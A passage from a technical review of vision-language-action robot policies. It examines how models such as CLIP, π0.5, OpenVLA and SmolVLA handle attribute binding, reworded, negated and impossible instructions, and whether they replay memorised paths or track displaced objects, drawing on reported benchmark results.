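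CLIP often fails to match attributes to the right objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, gave it images of two objects, each with the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time on simple coloured shapes and 50% to 51% on two sets of animal images. Guessing would give 50%. *ReCLIP* (2022) reports that CLIP was also close to chance at matching spatial relations, but good at detecting when a caption named an object that was not in the image.

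Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's representations lack the information about which colour goes with which object, or whether that information is present but lost when CLIP compares image with text. They trained separate linear probes on the image and text representations. The image probe identified the colour of a given shape with 96% accuracy, against 12% for guessing, and the text probe reached 100%. The probes' training data did not include the test combinations, so the probes could not have memorized them.

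The researchers also trained CLIP-style networks to behave as true bags of words. Probes still reached 66% accuracy on their image representations and 85% on their text representations. Probe accuracy on images is therefore more convincing evidence of binding than accuracy on text, since a probe can do well on text even when the network was not trained to bind anything. Binding in images weakened as scenes became more crowded, with probe accuracy falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

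If both sides contain the information, a simple adjustment might be enough to line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text representation by a matrix A before the comparison:

score = ⟨f_image, A f_text⟩

They trained A on correct captions and on captions with the attributes swapped. Accuracy on the coloured shapes rose from 58% to 95%, which is strong evidence that CLIP loses track of which attribute belongs to which object when it compares image and text. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training never required its image and text representations to agree on these pairings, because the right caption can usually be found from the things it names. The gain was smaller on ordinary photographs, with accuracy rising from 62% to 74% on one test with swapped words.

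CLIPort is directly exposed to this weakness because it multiplies CLIP's text and image features. The backbones of VLA models instead process individual words and image patches together, so no single list has to summarise the sentence. But models of this kind also make binding errors, and *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) notes that they make more when the objects in an image share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found that in a search for a green T among green Ls and red Ts, a model's attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. The error with the yellow lotion bottle could be of the same kind, but neither study tested a robot.

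### Picking one of five objects

Emukpere and colleagues tested SmolVLA on picking objects from a simulated table and found that it failed completely when familiar objects were in places where it had not seen them. Another experiment indicates how it finds objects. They gave each of five objects its own region of the table, then enlarged the regions step by step and trained SmolVLA anew each time. The results in the table are percentages of 100 trials.

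| Where each object could stand | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Its own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Its own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm area | 2 | 12 | 4 |

The last column has to be read alongside the region sizes. In the smallest regions, an arm that always went to the centre would end within 5 cm of the object without using its cameras. In the 12 × 16 cm regions, it would do so only about 41% of the time if the objects were spread evenly. SmolVLA did so 100% of the time, so it must have used its cameras to find the object within the region. It probably used the object's name to choose the region, much as in instruction-keyed retrieval.

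When objects could be placed anywhere, an object's name no longer indicated which region it was in. An arm that stopped at a random point would end within 5 cm of a given object about 4% of the time, and SmolVLA came that close to the right object in 4% of trials. π0.5 did so in 16% of trials, so it had some ability to find the right object.

Emukpere and colleagues attribute the collapse to a failure to select the target, because SmolVLA's success rose from 2% to 15% when there was only one object on the table. But adding a second object evidently disrupted the movement as well as the choice. SmolVLA grasped something in 24% of trials with one object and in only 4% with two. If the second object had affected only the choice of target, SmolVLA would still have grasped one of the two about 24% of the time.

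### Asking for an object that is not there

A complementary check puts a single object on the table and asks for another. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* paired each of four requested objects (ketchup, mustard, a coffee bag and a bottle of olive oil) with each of the same four objects displayed alone. It ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times on a real robot and recorded how often the robot picked up the displayed object. A grounded policy should pick it up only in the four combinations where the request matches the object.

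π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 often had pick-up rates above 75% for objects that did not match the instruction. In a separate test of 100 trials per policy, π0.5 left the wrong object alone about 40% of the time, while π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 did so 10% to 15% of the time.

This is unsurprising given the fine-tuning data. All 2,000 demonstrations paired a single object with an instruction to pick it up, so the robot never needed the object's name and had no examples of declining. The matrix therefore shows that the wrong name did not stop the robot from grasping, but not that the robot would fail to use a name to choose between two objects.

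The same researchers also tested whether π0 could pick the right object. With four other objects on the table, it succeeded in 5% of trials. When told to take the left, middle or right object of three, it succeeded in 20%. A policy that chose at random but made no other errors would score 20% on the first task and 33% on the second, so the extra objects must have either caused other errors too or biased π0 towards the wrong objects. A version of π0 scored 85% and 73% when a separate vision-language model hid the irrelevant objects from it.

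Whether these models grasp unconditionally depends on the scene. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a red block replaced the red apple that the robot was supposed to pack. π0.5 left the block alone in 85% of trials, so it was not relying only on colour and position. In cluttered scenes with new layouts, however, policies tended to grasp any prominent object within reach.

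### Telling a binding error from other failures

A robot that is told to pick up the red block but takes the blue one may have ignored the instruction, misjudged the colours or combined the words wrongly. If it picks up nothing, it may have chosen the right block but failed to grasp it. A well-chosen comparison can distinguish these causes.

Target replacement, such as asking for the blue block instead of the red one, can reveal whether a robot ignored the colour word. In a test with red and blue objects, Li and colleagues found that Motus succeeded in 40% of individual trials but followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs, while π0.5 followed both in 29 of 40. Without the second instruction, a policy that always prefers one object can appear to understand what it was told. On Li and colleagues' ManipScope benchmark, for example, policies succeeded 77.0% of the time when told to move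 the smaller block, which they tended to move anyway.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that picking the wrong object does not show whether the policy misperceived the objects or disregarded the request. A better comparison tests colour and shape separately, then together. If the robot can find a red block among blue blocks, and a red block among red cups, it can see those colours and shapes. If it then fails to find the red block when the table holds both blue blocks and red cups, its problem is combining the two properties.

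Li and colleagues came close to this with a task that specified both colour and category. In 14 of 35 trials, the first object the robot touched had only one of the two properties. That fits a binding error, but touching objects at random would also produce partial matches. For image models, *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates answers that give an object its neighbour's attribute from answers that name something absent from the image. The first kind of error suggests that the model detected the property but assigned it to the wrong object.

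If a robot fails a grasp but succeeds when given a direct instruction that requires the same movement, it had the necessary skill. *Spa-Bench* makes this comparison. Recording which object the robot goes for also helps, and *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) reports commitments to a wrong target separately from completed tasks. Equally low scores can have different causes. On ManipScope, policies succeeded in fewer than 10% of trials both when told to take the block on a plate and when told to take the block behind a can. In the plate task, 71.8% of the failures moved only a wrong object, which suggests that the policies chose the wrong one. In the can task, 60.1% of the failures moved nothing, so the low score is weak evidence about whether the policies understood "behind".

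## Rewording, negation, new verbs and impossible requests

A policy that ignores language performs the same however an instruction is paraphrased. Stable performance under rewording is therefore evidence of understanding only if the same policy also behaves differently when the meaning changes. The meaning can change when an instruction adds the word "not", uses a new verb, or asks for something that isn't there.

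By 2024, researchers were testing robots on varied wordings of instructions. Embodied Red Teaming used a vision-language model to write different instructions for a robot's tasks, and LADEV automatically generated paraphrases for simulated tests. Two later benchmarks built on LIBERO seem to contradict each other. LIBERO-Plus described policies as largely insensitive to wording, while LIBERO-Para found that rewording caused large drops in performance.

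### Ten policies with reworded instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* used a language model to rewrite instructions in three ways. For "push the plate to the front of the stove", the first version adds context ("before turning on the burner"). The second replaces plain nouns with descriptions, so the plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". The third gives the desired result but not the action ("make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove").

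The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. Nora, WorldVLA and UniVLA are other VLA models, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 49.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 73.2 | 22.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all suites together | 97.6 | 83.6 | 14.0 |
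| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 33.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 67.0 | 20.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 44.2 | 34.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 23.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 80.1 | 17.4 |

The average drop is 25.3 points, the second smallest of the seven kinds of change that *LIBERO-Plus* tested, but it is small only compared with the effect of moving the camera or the arm. "Largely insensitive" fairly describes some OpenVLA-OFT versions, but not OpenVLA, which lost about two-thirds of its successes.

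Averaging over four suites can also hide a large effect. A policy that needs the text only on Goal could lose 40 points there but only 10 overall.

### LIBERO-Para and IndustrialVLA-Bench

*LIBERO-Para* (2026) avoids this dilution by rewording only the ten Goal instructions. It varies the wording of the action and the object separately, which gives 4,092 paraphrases. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 870 change only the action wording, 259 change only the object wording, and 2,963 change both. An overall score therefore mostly reflects instructions with both changes. *LIBERO-Para* also proposes a metric, PRIDE, which accounts for how far each paraphrase departs from the original in meaning and sentence structure.

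Seven VLA models lost between 22 and 52 points on reworded instructions. *LIBERO-Para* attributes most of the loss to new words for objects and concludes that policies match the surface wording of instructions. In most failures, the policy seemed to have mistaken one task for another. However, when the developers fine-tuned only π0.5's action module and left its backbone unchanged, some failed attempts stayed close to a successful path. In those trials, the policy may have identified the right task but failed to carry it out.

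In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six newer policies on both sets of paraphrases. The six include the VLA models UnifoLM-VLA-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and the world-action model Cosmos Policy.

| Policy | Goal, original wording | LIBERO-Para | LIBERO-Plus, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9 | 75.7 | 89.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 99.3 | 74.3 | 83.9 |
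| π0.5 | 97.9 | 71.3 | 86.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9 | 70.5 | 89.1 |
| FastWAM | 96.5 | 51.2 | 67.0 |

The policies score within three points of each other on Goal with the original wording, but they range from 51% to 82% on LIBERO-Para. FastWAM's low score suggests that learning to predict future images doesn't by itself make a policy robust to new wording.

The policies also rank differently on the two sets of paraphrases. Cosmos Policy comes second on LIBERO-Plus but fifth on LIBERO-Para. The rank correlation between the two sets is only 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order, and this estimate is rough because it covers just six policies. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single score for language robustness would depend heavily on how the paraphrases were made. The choice of tasks probably matters too, since most of the LIBERO-Plus paraphrases come from suites where a policy can often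 infer the task from the scene.

### Rewording hurts where success depends on the instruction

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested this explanation directly. They gave each policy the instruction for another task in the same scene and measured how often it still completed the original task. The difference shows how much its success depends on the instruction:

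reliance = success with the right instruction − success with a wrong one

paraphrase cost = success with the right instruction − success with a paraphrase

If a paraphrase harms a policy's performance no more than a wrong instruction does, then the policy's reliance on its instructions limits how much rewording can lower its performance. A policy that doesn't rely on its instructions at all would then perform just as well when they are reworded.

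The researchers measured how much three policies relied on the instruction and how much paraphrasing it lowered their success on the four LIBERO suites. Paraphrases lowered success only where a policy relied heavily on the instruction. OpenVLA relied on it for nearly all its success on every suite, and a single paraphrase lowered its Spatial score from 85.6% to 47.6%. Paraphrases hurt OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on Goal, where all their success depended on the instruction.

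This explains much of the apparent conflict. A policy's average drop can be small because it hardly needs the text in some suites, even if it loses much more on Goal. But how much a policy relies on the instruction doesn't determine how much it loses. On Goal, where both policies needed the instruction, OpenVLA lost 36.8 points with paraphrased instructions and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10.4.

The kind of paraphrase also matters. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on the same suite with the paraphrases from *LIBERO-Para*, which deliberately changes references to objects, whereas Li and colleagues had told their language model to preserve every one of them.

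When one of the researchers read 240 of the generated paraphrases, 78 seemed to ask for a different task from the original instruction, although a language model had approved them. When the team used only the remaining paraphrases, the estimated drops in performance stayed within their original margins of error. Other benchmarks that rely on automatic rewriting may have the same problem.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the loss by giving the policy several wordings at once and executing the action closest to all the others. They describe the action from wording k as

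A⁽ᵏ⁾ = a* + b_k + ε_k,

where a* is a correct action, b_k is the systematic error caused by that wording, and ε_k is random error. Combining several answers reduces the random part, but the systematic part remains unless the errors from different wordings cancel out. With three paraphrases, OpenVLA scored 53.2% on Spatial, still 32.4 points below its score with the training instruction. The errors were therefore largely systematic.

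Training on paraphrases worked much better. After OpenVLA was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations with varied wording, paraphrasing an instruction improved performance by 2.0 points, whereas it reduced performance by 32.0 points in a version given the same extra training with the original wording. The policy's reliance on the instruction did not change, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring the text. It could still have learned to attach many sentences to each familiar behaviour. The reliance test can't rule this out because its wrong instructions also came from familiar tasks.

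### The right bowl, but an unfinished task

A policy can also interpret a new word well enough to choose the right object but still fail to complete the task. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, tested GR00T N1.7 on two Spatial tasks that share a scene, which is unusual for that suite. One bowl stands on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet, and only the landmark in the instruction identifies the target.

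They replaced each landmark with five synonyms that did not occur in the fine-tuning instructions, such as "hotplate" and "sideboard", or with made-up words. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper came within 10 cm of the right bowl, then the percentage in which the robot completed the task.

| Landmark in the instruction | Bowl on the stove | Bowl on the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
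| Original word | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| Synonym | 95 / 90 | 89 / 68 |
| Made-up word | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 |

When the instruction used a synonym for the other landmark, the arm went to the other bowl in 41 of 50 trials in one task and in all 50 in the second task. So the policy's choice of bowl mostly followed the instruction's meaning, even when the wording changed.

Completion was less stable. In the 81 cabinet-task trials with synonyms that failed, the arm approached the right bowl 54 times, neither bowl 27 times, and never the wrong bowl. For the five synonyms with the lowest completion rates, the researchers replaced the internal encoding of the synonym with that of the original word, which raised completions from 158 to 244 out of 250. The robot could evidently perform the movement, but the encoding of the unfamiliar word interfered with it.

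This is good evidence that a word's meaning can affect which object the policy chooses, but it does not rule out instruction-keyed retrieval. Both bowls belong to demonstrated tasks, so a policy that retrieved the familiar instruction closest in meaning would choose the same bowl.

The pattern also did not hold for every landmark. In a task where the instruction describes the bowl as next to a ramekin, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 12.8% of trials with synonyms for "ramekin" and 70.9% with made-up words. In five of the ten Spatial tasks, removing the landmark phrase changed the completion rate by at most two percentage points.

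### Instructions in other languages

Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, evaluated policies on LIBERO in English and nine other languages and reported drops of 30% to 50%. They also found that a few steps in a task depended strongly on language and accounted for most of the failures.

*Beyond English* (2026) ran a similar test and included blank instructions for comparison. The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's success rates in percent. In each pair, the first number comes from *When Does Language Matter?* and the second from *Beyond English*.

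| Suite | English | French | Chinese | Arabic | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 / 93.5 | 64.0 / 84.5 | 55.8 / 90.0 | 52.8 / 78.0 | – / 80.0 |
| Object | 98.4 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 81.0 | 76.0 / 95.5 | 73.2 / 91.5 | – / 91.5 |
| Goal | 97.9 / 97.5 | 15.2 / 9.5 | 9.8 / 64.0 | 6.4 / 10.5 | – / 10.0 |

On Goal, success with French and Arabic instructions was little higher than the about 10% a policy can score without any instruction. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success in every language, but it also did so without an instruction, so its 97.6% in French is not evidence that it understands French.

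The two studies' results differ most for Chinese, where OpenVLA-OFT scored 9.8% on Goal in one and 64.0% in the other. Different translations or versions of the policy might explain the gap. In *Beyond English*, scores on Object were lower with French instructions (81.0%) than with blank ones (91.5%), so unfamiliar text may have disrupted the policy as well as failing to inform it.

### "Not" and "except"

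Negation reverses what an instruction asks for while leaving most of the words in place. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced NegaBench, which has ten simulated scenarios. The instructions exclude an object, an attribute such as a colour, the nearest or biggest item, a destination, or several of these at once. Each negated instruction, such as "pick up the drink that is not red", has affirmative counterparts in the same scene, such as "pick up the drink that is green". To succeed, the robot must complete the task and respect the exclusion.

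| Policy | Affirmative instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| π0 | 68.2% | 15.4% |
| π0.5 | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| π0.5, with another model rewriting the instruction | 71.6% | 55.7% |
| π0.5, also trained on negated demonstrations | 91.4% | 88.6% |

The first four rows describe policies trained only on affirmative demonstrations. Poor motor skills can't explain their low scores on negated instructions, because the affirmative versions require the same movements.

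In the two scenarios that exclude an attribute, the robot must choose between a red and a green drink or between a full and an empty cup. A robot that ignored its instruction and chose at random would be right about half the time, but π0.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of trials. It probably responded to "red" or "full" and disregarded "not". The scores alone cannot confirm this, because the negated sentence could also have disrupted the movement.

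A real robot running π0.5 completed 229 of 250 trials with affirmative instructions and 31 of 250 with negated ones. When told to put a bowl, but not the stainless-steel one, in the microwave, it failed all 50 times. It succeeded in 24 of 25 trials when the instruction named the ceramic bowl.

Having a vision-language model rewrite negated instructions as affirmative ones helped, but the model made mistakes, such as turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate".

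Li and colleagues also trained small extra layers to process each negated instruction more like a matching affirmative one. This raised π0.5's success on negated instructions to 88.5% without new demonstrations. On the real robot, the adapted policy still put the steel bowl in the microwave in 23 of 25 trials when told to, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid that bowl. But the researchers trained and tested the layers on the same negated instructions, so the policy could have learned what each sentence required without learning what "not" means in general.

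Grant and colleagues used a more direct prohibition, putting "do not" before the original task. π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. They conclude that π0.5 does not follow the meaning of instructions, but the test cannot show whether it missed the word "not" or ignored the whole sentence. The test also offers no alternative task, so the robot can obey only by refraining, which ordinary demonstrations don't teach.

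### New verbs for the same objects

Policies cope well with new words for the same action. Kurihara and Sunamoto changed the verb, the word order or the words for spatial relations in four Spatial tasks but kept the nouns. GR00T N1.7 still completed 98% to 99% of trials, about the same as with the original wording. This is weak evidence that the policy understood the verbs, because every Spatial instruction is to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate, so the verb never helps to identify the task.

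A verb with a different meaning is a better test. In Chen and colleagues' Goal trials, π0.5 usually carried on with the original task when only the verb changed. A policy that does the same task whether or not a new verb changes the meaning is probably relying more on the nouns. However, the results for the two kinds of verb change come from different policies, and Wulff and Cangelosi found that changed verbs can affect a policy's predicted movements.

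Lack of skill could also explain some of these failures. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using an object for which the robot has learned two actions, such as a drawer it can both open and close. They could leave the drawer half open, so that both actions are possible, and tell the robot to close it. If the robot opened it instead, it would clearly have ignored or misread the verb.

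### Requests that the scene makes impossible

If the requested object is missing, the robot should stop or tell the user. Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a LIBERO scene and still asked for it. The arm reached to where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When another object is present, the robot may take it instead, as π0 and π0.5 often did in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*.

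A policy can fail on a request for a missing object even if it interpreted the request correctly. If it outputs only movements, it has no way to report that the object is missing, and its demonstrations normally contain no examples of refusing.

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model to handle false-premise instructions, which refer to objects or conditions that are absent from the scene. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, uses pairs of valid and false-premise instructions to teach the model to detect a false premise, respond in words and, where possible, act on a plausible alternative. They report that it improved the detection of false premises by 58.89% over the comparison models and successful responses to them by 27.89%.

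ICBench (2026) also tests instructions that the scene contradicts. Li, Sun and colleagues cite related work that found VLA models can carry out visually plausible actions even when the instruction is contradictory.

Testing for refusal has the same weakness as testing for stability under rewording, because a policy that never moves would pass every test with an impossible request. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each impossible instruction with a valid counterpart. The impossible instructions contradict themselves, name a missing object, or describe a spatial relation that is false in the scene. The benchmark runs both instructions in each pair with and without explicit guidance about such conflicts. If guidance makes the robot refuse valid requests as well as impossible ones, the robot has become more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

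## Whether the robot pursues an object or replays a path

When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on nothing and seemed to be replaying a stored movement. Other failures, such as taking the soup when told to take the milk, could come either from replay or from a policy that pursues the wrong object wherever it is on the table. Both explanations predict the same path while every object is in its usual place, but different paths once that object is moved.

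There is also a possibility in between. Memory might select a familiar behaviour and a rough place to reach for, while the cameras guide the arm to whatever stands near that place. Let m be the usual position of the target in the selected task, and xᵢ the position of object i in the present scene. A policy that replays a path aims at m. A policy that selects by memory and steers by sight aims at the object

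i* = argmin over i of ‖xᵢ − m‖,

the one closest to the usual place. A grounded policy aims at the object that the instruction names. The table shows where each idealised policy would go if the instruction stayed the same.

| Change in the scene | Replays a path | Selects by memory, steers by sight | Pursues the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target removed | Old place | Nearest remaining object, or old place | Nothing to pursue |
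| Target moved 10 cm | Old place | Target | Target |
| Target and another object trade places | Other object | Other object | Target |
| They trade places and the other object moves a further 10 cm | Old place, now empty | Other object | Target |

### Removed and displaced objects

Zhou and colleagues also put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, and the arm grasped the soup. They explain both this and the grasp at empty space as the replay of a familiar trajectory. The soup result is equally consistent with a policy that steers by sight, since an object was in the usual place. The grasp at empty space is better evidence for replay, although a policy that finds nothing near the place it has selected might go there anyway. Both examples come from a single task, and the paper does not report the model's name or the number of trials.

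In their displacement test, they moved the target object progressively further from its usual position and measured success. Success fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. They report that even when the offset was small, the gripper moved towards the memorised location.

The paper does not define the units. If they are metres, the usual unit in such simulators, the limits are 20 and 40 cm. A gripper following a fixed path would miss an object that had moved by a few centimetres, so any success at 10 or 15 cm would be evidence against replay. The curves also record only success, so a robot that reached a displaced object but could not grasp it would score zero, just like one that went to the object's old position.

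### Writing one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues make the strongest case for replay. They argue that fine-tuned VLA models learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. To test this, they recorded a policy's internal activations while it successfully performed task A. They then ran the policy on task B, in task B's scene, and at every time step t replaced the activations in certain layers l with the recorded ones:

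H_B(t, l) ← H_A(t, l)

In π0.5, they did this in the last two of the action module's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that encode the coming movements. They reasoned that the arm should reach for the cup in the new scene if the activations represented a task such as "pick up the cup", and go to where the cup had stood in the old scene if the activations represented a path.

To score each trial, they compared the robot's action a with the actions recorded for the two tasks:

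Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The cosine measures how closely two actions point in the same direction, so a positive Δ means the robot moved more like it does in task A. The override rate is the share of positive values, excluding near-ties, where Δ is within 0.05 of zero. The table gives the rate as a percentage, both with and without near-ties.

| Policy | Trials | Override, near-ties left out | Override, near-ties counted | Completed task B |
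|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Only π0.5 has a high rate on both measures. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes the 60% of its steps counted as near-ties. GR00T N1.5's 6.7% was calculated from 180 trials by comparing the gripper's velocity instead of the action, so it is not strictly comparable with the other figures.

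Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its action module alternates between reading the backbone and processing its own activations. But the intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, because they could replace only part of each layer's output and some of the live computation remained.

In π0.5, random activations of the same size produced an override rate of 45.5% in 200 trials, about what chance would give. The recorded activations therefore redirected the arm because of what they contained, not just because they disturbed the network.

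The experiment still cannot show that π0.5 normally replays paths. The last layer's output determines the movement, so replacing it with recorded activations leaves the live camera images almost no way to influence the arm. Grant and colleagues confirmed this by also reusing the random noise from which the original movement had started, which made the network reproduce the recorded action exactly. Even a perfectly grounded policy would repeat the old movement in the new scene, because its recorded activations would encode a movement towards the cup's old position.

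This also explains why the result barely depends on the training data. The override rate was 54 out of 54 whether π0.5 had learned from 168 or 1,693 demonstrations, as expected if the injection fixes the movement regardless of how the policy learned it.

A partial injection leaves the cameras some influence. Grant and colleagues mixed live and recorded activations in different proportions, with 35 trials at each setting. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the mix, the robot moved as in task A in four trials and still completed task B in 19. When they made up half, it moved as in task A in 34. Recorded activations can evidently override an equal share of live ones, but in ordinary use there are no recorded activations.

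The override rate is also a lenient measure of replay. In one set of 54 trials, shuffling the recorded steps lowered the rate only from 100% to 87%, although a robot that performs the steps in random order is not following the original path. Comparing complete gripper paths gives more convincing evidence of replay. In 87% of 338 trials, the robot's path was closer to the path from task A than to that from task B.

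### A real arm and an object that has moved

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. When they gave the toy instruction but injected activations from the stacking task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they gave the stacking instruction but injected activations from the toy task, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. In 49 trials without injection, the arm never performed the wrong task.

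They then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm and injected the recorded activations again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position. If another block was there, the arm picked it up, and if nothing was there, the gripper closed on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours wrong. Moving the object about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

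In a control condition, the same policy received the instruction for the recorded task and no injected activations, and it reached the displaced object. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed coordinates in the 50 trials are therefore a property of the injected movement. They give no trial count for the control, but it is the only part of the experiment that tests the policy with its vision intact. Its result suggests that the policy pursues the object, and does not support their broader conclusion that these policies normally execute movements tied to coordinates.

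Grant and colleagues' evidence from ordinary simulated trials is more limited. In one LIBERO-Long task, π0.5 failed from 25 consecutive starting arrangements, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed from all of those 25, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23. Grant and colleagues interpret this as brittleness around particular object coordinates. The object could equally have been hard to grasp in those arrangements, since success rates don't show where the arm went.

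### Following an object that has moved 10 cm

In some of their 381 labelled trials of π0.5, Chen and colleagues left the network unaltered, kept a LIBERO-Object instruction the same, and changed only the positions of the objects.

| Change | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target trades places with another object | 30 | 25 kept to the original place, 3 went to the named object, 2 did another task |
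| Target moves 10 cm | 30 | 25 followed the target, 4 did another task, 1 moved incoherently |
| Target trades places with another object, which then moves 10 cm | 9 | 9 followed the other object |

π0.5's success with the 10 cm shifts is hard to explain as replay, because LIBERO's layouts hardly vary. In nine out of ten ordinary Object tests, the objects and fixtures are on average within 0.3 cm of their positions in the closest demonstration. π0.5 usually reached the extra 10 cm, although it had seen almost nothing in that task that could have taught it to do so.

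In the nine combined trials, π0.5 took the wrong object, the one nearest the usual place, and adjusted its reach to where that object now stood. This rules out a policy that replays a path, which would have closed its gripper on the empty spot, and one that pursues the named object, which would have gone to that object's new place. The behavior is consistent with a policy that chooses an object from memory and uses vision to guide its reach.

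There were only nine trials, all from one suite. The changes also appear to affect only the starting layout. If so, the trials show that π0.5 located an object in an unfamiliar position, but not that it would have changed course if someone had moved the object during the reach.

Not all policies adjust this well. GR00T N1.7 followed the change in only 11 of its 69 trials on Object, so it did so in at most 11 of the 30 trials with 10 cm shifts. Its success rate after a position swap was also close to zero in every suite, so replay may describe GR00T N1.7 better than it describes π0.5.

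### Why the two sets of results differ

Most of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in whether live images could affect the movement. In Grant and colleagues' displaced-object test, π0.5 went to the recorded position when injected activations blocked the images' influence, and to the displaced object when they did not. In Chen and colleagues' trials, the images could always affect the movement.

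The earlier experiments with inserted internal states fit the same pattern. Chen and colleagues' frozen encodings often redirected the arm but never led to a completed task. Li's edits, which let the policy keep receiving current images, usually did lead to one. A policy seems to need current images to handle objects successfully, even when its choice of task doesn't depend on them.

A policy that can adjust its reach by 10 cm may also fail when the object is 40 cm away, either because it no longer connects the object with the task or because it has never learned to move there. On a real UR5e arm, Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. It succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout but in only 3 of 40 when the objects and the box were in new places. A version trained on a quarter of the demonstrations did about as badly in the new places, so more demonstrations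 in the same layout had not widened the range over which the policy could adjust.

These UR5e failures do not show where the arm went, and both the object and the box had moved. The arm may have replayed a path, tried and failed to reach the object, or grasped the object and then failed to place it.

The idea that a policy selects a movement from memory and uses vision to steer it accounts for most of the evidence on π0.5. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' test, in which π0.5 tended to go to the requested object's usual place, and Emukpere and colleagues' experiments, in which SmolVLA could find objects only within their familiar regions.

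Chen and colleagues provide further support from recorded images of the UR5e. They swapped either the part of π0.5's internal encoding that came from the instruction or the part that came from the images. Swapping the instruction part turned the predicted movement towards a different target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about one fifth for the image part, so the instruction had more influence on the choice of target. Because the images were recorded, the test did not measure how the arm would have corrected its course as new ones arrived.

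A more decisive test would move the object while the arm was reaching, without changing the network, and record where the gripper closed. Repeating the nine combined trials at several distances would show how far an object can be from its usual place before the policy stops following it. Grant and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, moving the whole scene together. If the arm moved with the scene, its target would depend on the surrounding objects rather than on absolute coordinates.

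### How far recall alone can go on LIBERO

A policy can also use camera images to guide its movements without representing objects, by repeatedly looking up the recorded movement that best fits the current image. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) presents one such policy, HAVM. Its memory for LIBERO holds 246,669 frames from 1,533 demonstrations of 40 tasks. For each frame, it stores a key, which summarises the images, the robot's state and the instruction, and a value, which is the next 16 commands.

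During a trial, HAVM computes a key q for the current moment and compares it with every stored key:

γᵢ = kᵢ · q + λ(u(ℓᵢ) · u(ℓ) − 1)

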